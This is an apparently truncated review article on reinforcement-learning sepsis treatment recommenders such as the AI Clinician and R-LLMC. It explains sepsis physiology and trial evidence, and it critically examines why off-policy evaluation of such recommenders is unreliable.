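# Machine-learning treatment recommenders for sepsis: clinical validation, oversight and liability

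## Sepsis treatment and how software learns to recommend it

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Besides antibiotics, patients need two treatments to support their circulation, intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). Doctors disagree about how much of each a given patient should get. Treatment recommenders are programs that propose a dose for a patient using rules learned from the records of thousands of earlier patients.

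### What the treatment has to correct

The standard measure of organ failure in intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each. Under Sepsis-3, the current definition, a patient with an infection has sepsis once the total score rises at least 2 points above the patient's baseline.

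*Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019) gives two reasons why the circulation fails. Inflammation widens the blood vessels, so the patient's blood no longer fills them. It also makes the vessel walls leak, which leaves less blood in circulation. Vasopressors compensate for the widening and fluids for the leak, though Komorowski acknowledges that this is a simplification.

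Either fault lowers the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Organs such as the brain and kidneys can keep their blood flow steady over a range of pressures, but below about 60 mm Hg the flow falls with the pressure. The formal criteria for septic shock are that, despite fluids, the patient needs vasopressors to hold the MAP at 65 mm Hg and has a blood lactate (a sign of tissue distress) above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, as Habli, Lawton and Porter note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020).

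Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, and untreated patients die quickly, but too much treatment is also harmful. The standard fluid is a crystalloid, a salt solution that passes freely through vessel walls, so each litre adds only about 200 mL to the volume of the blood plasma. Much of the rest ends up in the tissues, where it can cause swelling in the lungs and other organs. Large volumes also dilute the factors that make blood clot. In a trial in Zambia, patients on an early resuscitation protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours and 48.1% died in hospital, compared with 2.0 litres and 33% under usual care. That was a very large dose for small patients in a hospital with few means of supporting their breathing, and Prescott and colleagues think harm from fluid generally begins well above the volumes they advise.

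Vasopressors carry different risks from fluids. They make the heart work harder, can disturb its rhythm, and can narrow blood vessels so much that tissue dies from lack of blood. Neither treatment repairs the leaking vessels. Komorowski cites studies in which about half of all fluid doses did not increase the heart's output, so those patients took the risk without benefiting.

### Why the right dose is uncertain

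The most direct comparison of the two treatments is the randomised trial CLOVERS. The trial, reported by Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023) in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, enrolled 1,563 adults at 60 US centres between March 2018 and January 2022. All had a known or suspected infection and a systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) that stayed below 100 mm Hg after at least a litre of fluid. For 24 hours, the restrictive group got vasopressors first and extra fluid only for signs of severe depletion, while the liberal group got two more litres of fluid first, then more as needed, with vasopressors in reserve.

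Over the 24 hours, the median patient received 1,267 mL of fluid in the restrictive group and 3,400 mL in the liberal group, while 59% of the restrictive group and 37% of the liberal group received vasopressors. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group and 14.9% of the liberal group had died before discharge home. Mortality was therefore 0.9 percentage points lower in the restrictive group, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher.

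Fluid dose may still matter despite the CLOVERS result. The trial was designed to detect a drop of 4.5 points and planned for 2,320 patients, but its monitoring board stopped it early because it was unlikely to show a difference. Doctors had to approve each patient's entry, so people who plainly needed fluid, or plainly could not take any more, were mostly left out. An average effect of zero could also hide fluid saving some patients and killing others. Shapiro and colleagues looked for such groups by age, heart failure, kidney disease, severity and several other traits, and found none. Treatment recommenders are built in the hope that a much more detailed description of the patient would reveal them. The CLOVERS result is consistent with that hope, but equally consistent with either approach being fine for most patients like these.

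The guideline reflects this uncertainty. Of the 129 statements in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), these bear most directly on fluid and vasopressor doses:

| Decision | Advice | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fluids | At least 30 mL per kg of body weight within 3 hours | Conditional | Low |
| Order of treatment | Fluid first, then vasopressors if pressure stays low | Conditional | Very low |
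| Pressure target | MAP of 65 mm Hg | Strong | Moderate |
| Target from age 65 | MAP of 60–65 mm Hg | Conditional | Low |
| Fluid after the first 30 mL/kg | Either a liberal or a restrictive approach | Conditional | Low |
| Second vasopressor | Add vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing | Conditional | Moderate |

"Conditional" means that most patients should get the treatment, but circumstances may justify something else. The international panel advises at least 30 mL/kg, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg man. That figure rests on observational studies, since no trial has compared different starting volumes. The European intensive care society advises *up to* 30 mL/kg. On later fluids, Prescott and colleagues pooled four trials with 3,320 patients and found a mortality ratio of 1.00 between the restrictive and liberal approaches (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

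The guideline names norepinephrine as the first-choice vasopressor but does not set a dose at which to add vasopressin. It reports that panel members who add vasopressin do so at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kg per minute. It also cites a machine-learning model that suggested adding vasopressin at a median of 0.20, whereas the clinicians in the same records had added it at 0.37. The panel made no recommendation based on this comparison.

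### Recommenders and alerts

Most sepsis software issues alerts rather than treatment recommendations. An alert estimates the chance that a patient has sepsis or will soon develop it, and warns staff when the estimate passes a threshold. The staff then decide what to do. Hospitals already use such alerts. A treatment recommender proposes a dose for a patient who already has sepsis.

Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) review the two families separately in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, and within fluid management they distinguish predictive from prescriptive tools. A predictive tool forecasts a patient's response, for example by estimating from a heart ultrasound whether more fluid would raise the heart's output, and leaves the doctor to choose the dose. A prescriptive tool selects the dose itself.

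Sepsis alerts are easier to test than treatment recommendations. Researchers can check an alert against what happened, because the patient eventually either turns out to have sepsis or does not (though doctors may disagree about the diagnosis). They cannot check a recommendation this way, because if the software proposes 500 mL of fluid and the doctor gives none, nobody learns what 500 mL would have done to that patient. A good record for sepsis alerts is therefore little evidence that a dosing program is safe.

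### Reinforcement learning at one bedside

The best-known recommenders use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that searches for the rule for choosing actions that yields the most total reward over a sequence of decisions. In theory, it suits sepsis treatment because each dose changes the patient's condition, which affects what dose is needed next.

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with pneumonia has a MAP of 58 and a lactate of 4 at noon. Her kidney function is declining, and she has had two litres of fluid. Together, these facts describe her *state*. The fluid and vasopressor she gets over the next four hours are the *action*. At four o'clock she is in a new state, perhaps with better blood pressure but worse lungs, and the doctor chooses again. Nobody can know at noon which state she will reach, so the model uses *transition probabilities*, the chance of each next state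 given the present state and the action. A *policy* specifies an action for every state. In its simplest form, it is a table with states in one column and doses in the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares the transition probabilities to a prognosis and the policy to a clinical protocol.

The *reward* defines success for the algorithm. Suppose it is plus 100 if the woman survives, minus 100 if she dies, and zero at every step before that. Achieving a good blood pressure or sparing her a month on a ventilator then counts only if it affects whether she lives.

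A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by γ. If survival at the end of the eighteenth four-hour step earns 100 points, then with γ = 0.99 it is worth 100 × 0.99^17, or about 84 points, at the time of the first decision. With γ = 0.8 it would be worth about 2 points, and rewards beyond the next day would have little effect on the program's recommendations.

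The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. If a moderate dose of vasopressor gives our patient a 70% chance of moving to a state worth 60 points and a 30% chance of moving to one worth minus 20, its Q-value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20), or about 36. If giving more fluid instead makes the two outcomes equally likely, its Q-value is about 20, so the policy picks the vasopressor. Leaving the discount aside, an expected reward of 36 corresponds to a 68% chance of survival, and 20 corresponds to 60%.

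The calculation relies on the *Markov assumption*, that what happens next depends only on the patient's present state and the action taken. Two patients with a MAP of 58 therefore count as the same case, even if one has been getting worse all morning and the other is recovering, unless something in the description of the state distinguishes them. Habli and colleagues point out that a program that ignores earlier states may propose an abrupt change in vasopressor dose where a doctor would adjust it gradually.

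Programs that play board games learn these values by playing millions of games, badly at first. No one can do that with patients, and Komorowski notes that medicine has no simulator good enough to replace them. The sepsis program therefore has to learn from doses that doctors have already given.

### Building the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which a team at Imperial College London and its partners presented in 2018, set the pattern for these systems. The team started from MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They looked for adults with a suspected infection, defined as having antibiotics and laboratory cultures within a set time of each other, and a SOFA score of at least 2, assuming a baseline of zero for every patient. After exclusions, 17,083 admissions remained.

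The team excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive and their decisions would have misled an algorithm trained on them. The database did not flag such cases directly, so the team inferred them from patients who had been on vasopressors, came off them by the end of the recorded period and died within a day.

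For each admission, the team took up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 features, covering age and other personal details, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors given so far. When a measurement was missing, the team reused the patient's last value for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps with values from similar patients.

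No two rows are alike, so the team used a clustering algorithm (k-means) to sort them into 750 groups of similar rows, and each group became a state. Two more states stood for death and discharge. The number 750 is a compromise, since fewer groups would combine dissimilar patients and more would leave too few examples in each.

**Actions.** For each four-hour step the team recorded the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They split each into five levels, none at all plus four bands holding equal shares of the remaining doses, which makes 25 combinations. The bands are coarse at the top:

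| Level | Fluid over 4 hours (mL) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The AI Clinician treats 600 millilitres and three litres of fluid as the same action. Its developers also converted all vasopressor doses to norepinephrine equivalents, so it recommends a dose but not a specific drug. It therefore cannot help clinicians decide when to add vasopressin, which the guideline addresses.

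Using 80% of the admissions (13,666), the team counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into probabilities. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which confines the program to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. A rule of this kind was needed because many combinations of state and action have few examples. The admissions yield at most about 246,000 four-hour steps, an average of 13 for each combination of the 750 states and 25 actions. Since doctors favour some doses heavily, many combinations have far fewer.

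**Reward.** The system received a reward of +100 if a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if the patient had died. A discount factor of 0.99 made a late death count nearly as much as an early one. There was no reward for reaching a target blood pressure, so the system does not aim for one.

**Learning.** The team first put a value on the clinicians' policy, the pattern of treatment in the records. The algorithm picked a past patient at random, went through the steps from last to first, and after each one nudged the Q-value of the dose the doctor had chosen:

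Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward at that step, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and the next dose, and α, which Komorowski set at 0.1, controls how much each update changes the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and the one calculated from the next step. The values had settled after 500,000 passes.

The team used policy iteration to find a better policy. This method starts with random doses, uses the transition probabilities to calculate each state's value under those doses, and switches every state to the dose with the highest Q-value. It repeats the calculation and switching until the doses stop changing. The resulting table lists one preferred action for each of 750 states. For a new patient, the software finds the state whose centre is nearest to the latest measurements, looks up the action, and proposes the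 median dose in that band.

The grouping depends partly on chance, so the team built 500 versions from different groupings. They chose one by its estimated value on the remaining 20% of admissions, then applied it to records from a second group of US hospitals.

### What the records leave out

Komorowski compares hospital data to a view of the body through a keyhole. The patient's true state is hidden, and the measurements are only clues to it. Mathematical models can account for this but are much harder to compute, and the team treated the measurements as if they were the state. They checked one consequence of the Markov assumption, that the time patients spend in a state should follow an exponential curve, and found that it did for nearly all states. This supports the assumption about how long patients stay in a state, but it does not test whether two patients in the same state with different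 histories have the same prospects.

The software lacks some information that is obvious at the bedside. Patients lose water through sweat and breath, which no device records. Habli and colleagues describe how the program can then recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A clinician may also disregard a bizarre blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software treats it as accurate. The four-hour step loses detail too, since nurses adjust care minute by minute and the AI Clinician kept only the highest vasopressor dose in each window.

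These gaps affect what the program learns as well as what it recommends. Suppose a doctor sees swollen legs, hears wet lungs and withholds fluid. The database records the low dose and the outcome but may not record the reason. The program can then put that patient in the same state as someone with similar numbers and dry lungs, and compare "less fluid" with "more fluid" as though the doctors had chosen between them at random. An unrecorded factor has affected both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Shapiro and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies of fluid volume, in which sicker patients tended to get more fluid, which could make fluid look deadlier than it was.

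## Estimating a recommender's value from past patients' records

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of patients whom doctors treated under one policy to estimate a different policy's *value*, the average discounted reward if doctors followed that policy. Developers start with this method because it puts nobody at risk.

The value of the clinicians' policy is easy to estimate because it is roughly the average outcome in the records. The learned policy's value is harder to estimate because no doctor in the records was following it. But some doctors happened to give the doses it would have recommended, and the most common method, *importance sampling*, weights their patients' outcomes to represent all patients.

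### Importance weights

Suppose half the patients in some state got the dose that the policy recommends. Each of them has to represent two patients, so each counts double. If only one in ten got it, each counts ten times. Over a whole stay these factors multiply, which gives the patient's importance weight:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)]

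Here π is the learned policy's probability of the recorded action in that state, μ is the clinicians' probability of the same action, and T is the number of decisions. If the policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, π is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement during the stay reduces the weight to zero.

The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards, Gᵢ:

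V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Take five hypothetical patients with two decisions each, ignoring the discount:

| Patient | Outcome | Doses matched the policy? | Clinicians' probability of each dose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Survived (+100) | Both | 0.5, then 0.5 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| B | Died (−100) | Both | 0.5, then 0.8 | 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 |
| C, D, E | Any | Not both | Any | 0 |

The estimate is (4 × 100 − 2.5 × 100) / 6.5, or 23.1. The outcomes of C, D and E do not affect it. If A had died, the estimate would have been −100, so one patient's outcome changes it by 123 points on a 200-point scale.

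The *effective sample size* measures how fragile such an average is:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the five patients, the effective sample size is 6.5² / (4² + 2.5²), or 1.9. Five equal weights would have given 5. The estimate is about as stable as an average over two patients, although the study could truthfully report a sample of five. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are, so even a large effective sample can consist of unusual patients.

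A simpler version of importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Its estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can fall outside the possible range. If A and B had both survived, it would have given 650 / 5 = 130, when the highest possible value is 100. The weighted version always stays within the range of observed outcomes. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as patients are added.

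### How few patients count

Sepsis treatment policies are hard to evaluate with this method because stays are long and the reward comes only at the end. If doctors have an 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of eighteen four-hour steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of agreement throughout is 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%. A test set of 3,417 admissions, the size the AI Clinician's developers used, would contain about 62 usable patients. Even 80% is a high estimate, since doctors in the AI Clinician's external test gave close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time.

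Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted the usable patients in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a policy on the same Boston database as the AI Clinician, again with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, 25 of them had a weight above zero. They call this count the effective sample size, and the formula above gives either the same number or a smaller one. They then tested the most favourable single-dose policy they could construct, which always picks the doctors' most common choice in each state. Under that policy, 167 patients had a weight above zero.

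The 25 patients who remain also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps against 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay gives fewer chances for the treatment given to differ from the recommended one. The estimated value of a recommender for three days of sepsis care therefore rested on patients who were in intensive care for an average of about fifteen hours.

Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis with diabetes, where a program can receive a reward at every step for keeping blood glucose in range, so evaluators can learn something from part of a patient's course. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* used the same weighted average for a dosing system that reached a proof-of-concept trial.

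Another problem is that importance sampling divides by the probability of each recorded decision, which, as *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out, is unknown for human doctors. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from the same records, and the errors multiply across steps. If the true probability of each dose is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4, the weight is 25% too large after one step and about 55 times too large after eighteen.

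### The AI Clinician's estimates

Because a single disagreement would discard a patient, the AI Clinician's developers softened the policy for the evaluation. The softened version assigns 99% probability to the recommended action and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24. Every patient then has some weight, but a mismatch still contributes about 2,400 times less to the numerator than a match.

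The researchers kept the version, out of 500, whose score on the held-out Boston admissions had the highest lower confidence bound. Luck tends to inflate the best of 500 scores, so the external test is the more important result. It used 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States, from a database held by the company Philips. That database did not record death within 90 days, so the test used death in hospital instead.

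The median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8) and 84.5 for the AI Clinician (84.3 to 87.7). The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the external database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under its recommendations. The developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those recommended, but this is a separate kind of evidence with its own problems.

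How large is a gain from 56.9 to 84.5? Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion, in which *m* is mortality and *T* the average number of steps:

V ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

With the AI Clinician's γ of 0.99 and the average of 14.4 steps in the developers' own data, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to about 17% mortality. Hospital mortality in the external group was actually 16.4%, so the conversion works tolerably well. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Ignoring the discount, which is the reading least favourable to the AI Clinician, still gives only 8%, half the real death rate. The developers noted that ten to fifteen years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality. It would be astonishing if changing fluid and vasopressor doses saved half or more of the patients who now die, and a fault in the estimate is a likelier explanation.

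The size of the advantage also depended on how the team modelled the clinicians. The team held the learned policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different groupings of patients. The AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these groupings, and the two ranges overlapped in the rest.

### The policy of giving nothing

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) begins its critique with a chart that the developers had published. The chart compared policies across the 500 versions, including the clinicians' policy, the learned policy, random doses, and never giving fluid or vasopressors. In most versions, giving neither scored higher than the clinicians' policy. Since untreated septic shock kills quickly, Jeter and colleagues concluded that either the model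 or the scoring method was flawed.

The team had asked for the code in October 2018 but received a link to it only in February 2019, so they rebuilt the method from its published description. They used 5,366 patients from the Boston database, who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and hourly time steps instead of four-hour ones. About 40% of these patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to about 30% mortality. By this estimate, the program again outperformed the doctors. The team then plotted the program's advice for one patient over a fifteen-hour stretch. It recommended no treatment during that time, even though the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of it.

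Jeter and colleagues attribute the high scores to the weights. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts in full against the clinicians' policy, but it counts for almost nothing in the learned policy's estimate if that policy would have chosen a different dose. A policy can therefore score well by choosing different doses from the doctors for the patients most likely to die. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* describes the extreme case, a policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors hardly ever withhold treatment from these patients, so these patients' weights fall towards zero and most of the deaths barely affect the policy's score.

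The developers replied in March 2019 in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the no-drug estimate draws only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, but deny that the learned policy benefits in the same way. They argue that its recommendations are further from no treatment than clinicians' own practice is, and that a strong bias towards untreated patients would have produced a program that mostly recommended no treatment.

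That argument fails because learning the doses and scoring them were separate steps. The AI Clinician learned its doses by policy iteration on the transition probabilities, and the team used the importance weights only to choose among the 500 finished versions. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor overall while its score still comes mainly from mild cases in which it happened to agree with the doctor. Finding out whether that happened would require examining the weights themselves. Jeter and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, make the same mistake when they write as though the program had learned from the weights to avoid difficult patients.

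The developers have the stronger argument about the reanalysis. It covered about a third as many patients, all sicker than average, and used a different time step and a newly built model, so it cannot show that the original results fail to reproduce. It also left out everyone who received only one of the treatments or neither, which removed the decision about whether to start a treatment. The single plotted patient is weak evidence too. Komorowski and colleagues observe that this patient's doctors had themselves tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor, which suggests that the record is missing some circumstance.

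The two teams also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues think a program rewarded only for survival never learns how its doses affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments which improve a short-term measurement have sometimes worsened survival. This is a fair defence of the reward, but a program rewarded only for survival gives doctors no quick sign at the bedside that it is working, so its evaluation depends almost entirely on the estimate of survival.

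Two objections to the external test are weaker than they look. The developers showed that about 10.4% of the Philips patients had sepsis, not the absurd 83.5% that Jeter and colleagues calculated from the published patient numbers. That calculation left out some 900,000 patients without signs of infection. The critics also found it suspicious that only 2.3% of the database reached the final analysis, but the developers had dropped hospitals that did not record infusion rates reliably. Norepinephrine alone appeared under more than 10,000 labels in the database. Dropping those hospitals was sensible, although it limits the test to hospitals with good records.

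Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fit the data. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This close match tests the model on doses that doctors usually gave, but the claimed improvement depends on doses they gave less often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, which the developers cite as reassurance that the program avoids exotic treatment. In the other 237 states, at most one patient in twenty had received the recommended action, so each match there multiplies a weight by 20 or more.

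Komorowski and colleagues concede that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem" and say the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

### Warnings from the developers' own collaborators

Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that counted 25 usable patients. That paper reproduces the no-treatment result and attributes it to the same cause: only low-risk patients remain in the calculation.

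Gottesman and colleagues compared several estimators on 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Calculating the value directly from a model of patients' transitions gave steadier but far too optimistic results, around 70. With their discount factor of 0.95, a value of about 50 corresponded to no deaths, so 70 implied both no deaths and much shorter stays. A hybrid method that combined a model with weights rated the learned policy above the doctors' decisions, but when the team removed the model from the calculation, they could no longer distinguish the advantage from noise.

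Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Almost none had gone untreated, so the algorithm had little evidence of deaths under minimal treatment and rated it higher. The AI Clinician guards against the most extreme cases of this error by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times.

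The grouping of patients into states mattered just as much. The team sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process with the same data and algorithm but different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. If the recommended dose depends this much on an arbitrary starting point, a high estimated value for one version is a poor reason to trust its advice for a particular patient.

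Gottesman and colleagues still see a use for old records, but they recommend that researchers examine the weights every time, keep to doses that doctors already use in similar patients, and offer several acceptable options instead of one, which leaves more patients with a usable weight. In their view, records can show which existing decisions worked best but cannot contain an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. Much the same team published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) in January 2019, a month before the dispute over the AI Clinician, to help observational data inform care safely.

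### Predicting outcomes instead of weighting patients

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights by learning the Q-values of the policy under test. It begins with a rough guess at the value of every dose in every state. For each recorded step, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, assuming that the policy under test chooses the doses from there on:

target = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

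A statistical model then learns to predict these targets from the state and the dose, and its improved predictions are used to compute new targets. These steps repeat until the predicted values stop changing much. The policy's score is the average of those values over the patients' first states.

FQE uses every patient's record, including those of patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy, so its estimates vary much less than weighted ones. It is less reliable for doses that doctors rarely gave. Suppose the policy recommends a high vasopressor dose for the woman with pneumonia and a pressure of 58, but almost nobody like her received one. FQE then extrapolates from different patients or different doses, and the confidence interval around its estimate can be narrow despite this guesswork.

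*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two methods by using importance weights to correct the FQE prediction's errors on the recorded patients. In principle, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, but in sepsis both are often poor.

Neither method can deal with confounding, which *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats as the core problem of the field. No calculation on the records can prove that they include every reason behind a doctor's choice of dose, so people who know how doctors decide have to make that judgement.

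Later work has found the estimates as unstable as the early warnings suggested. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation metric and the problem set-up, and in some set-ups random doses beat the learned policies. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimated mortality under the learned policies ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% depending on the reward used in training, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. A developer who chose the reward after seeing those results could report either a large benefit or a large harm.

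*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied both weighted importance sampling and FQE to three vasopressor policies and found wide variation and overlapping confidence intervals. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues avoided such estimators because of their variance and bias, and instead compared the doses that different versions of a recommender gave.

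### Policies built to be evaluated

One response is to design the recommender so that it can be tested on old records. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a program for low blood pressure in intensive care that gives advice only where doctors had treated similar patients in several reasonable ways. Its policies therefore remain close to current practice, and their effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, against 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data had reached a few hundred at most. All three versions of the program still scored better than current practice, at −0.30 to −0.48 against −0.67. Confounding could still explain the difference, but the result does not depend on just a handful of patients. Such a program can only choose among things doctors already do, which is arguably an advantage for a first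 clinical system.

R-LLMC applies the idea of an evaluable policy to a large language model. Free text from a chatbot cannot go into the weight formula, which needs the probability of each dose. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads the patient's measurements as labelled text and assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, having learned to imitate doctors' choices. The software draws eight proposals from these probabilities. A separate numerical model, trained on patients' outcomes, sets aside those whose value it is least sure of, where it can, and picks the highest-valued of the rest. The chance that dose *a* wins has an exact formula:

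π(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

F(a) is the total probability of all doses that the numerical model ranks no higher than *a*, and F⁻(a) is the same total without *a*. These totals are used to compute the numerator of the importance weight.

Pei and colleagues tested R-LLMC on 500 held-out patients from the Boston database, with rewards rescaled so that survival counts +1 and death −1:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate | Effective sample size (of 500) |
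|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Neural network modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Language model without sepsis training | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

R-LLMC's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' under the doubly robust method (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and it was also higher under fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Pei and colleagues warn against interpreting this difference as a difference in survival. Interpreted that way, 0.214 would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 per 100 died.

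The effective sample size was 1.9, the same as in the five-patient example. By the end of the stay, one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval looks reasonable because it was computed by resampling patients while holding every fitted model fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty in those models. The evaluation capped the ratio at each step at 20, and 47% of the steps reached the cap. Removing the cap barely changed the estimate (0.877).

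The other rows show that one estimate is a poor guide to the other. Random doses scored −1.498, below the worst possible value of −1, yet their FQE estimate was 0.395. The network modelled on the AI Clinician scored far below the doctors by one method and above them by the other.

Pei and colleagues put more trust in results on which both methods agree. That is reasonable up to a point, but the doubly robust estimate starts from the FQE predictions, so the two can share an error. FQE can also be checked against the clinicians' policy, the only one whose true value is roughly known. With 15.2% mortality and an average of just under ten steps, that value should be about 0.64. FQE estimated 0.567, which is about 0.07 too low, and R-LLMC's entire advantage by that method was 0.118. Some of the error probably affects both policies equally and cancels out, but nobody can tell how much.

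The language model did not cause the small effective sample size. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary numerical model trained to copy doctors, and used that model's choices without any selection by outcome, the effective sample size was still only 2.5, because small differences from the estimated clinicians' policy multiplied over the stay. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that had an effective sample size of 3.3 out of 2,531 admissions. An exact formula for the policy's probabilities makes the calculation possible, but a reliable estimate still requires enough past patients who received the recommended treatment.

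For a second test, at Peking University Third Hospital, the team blended each policy with the local doctors' practice until the weights were reasonably even. They left the language model unchanged, refitted the numerical parts on local data, and compared only vasopressor levels. Among these 571 patients, 34% of whom died, R-LLMC's estimated advantage was 0.058, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This comparison is better supported than the first, but it showed no clear benefit. The blending may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, because the patients were also sicker and the choice of treatments narrower.

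## Did patients do better when their treatment matched the recommendation?

Concordance analysis compares patients whose doctors gave roughly the recommended treatment with patients whose doctors gave something else. It is easier to understand than a weighted estimate, and it can use every patient. Researchers subtract the recommended dose from the dose each patient received and plot mortality against the difference. If mortality is lowest at zero and rises on either side, the graph forms a U, which can look like evidence that doctors should follow the program. The AI Clinician's developers reported this pattern.

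### How a useless policy can produce the same curve

Consider a hypothetical program that recommends no vasopressor for anyone:

| Patients | Dose received (micrograms per kg per minute) | Difference from recommended dose | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Moderately ill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Severely ill | 0.6 | 0.6 | 45% |

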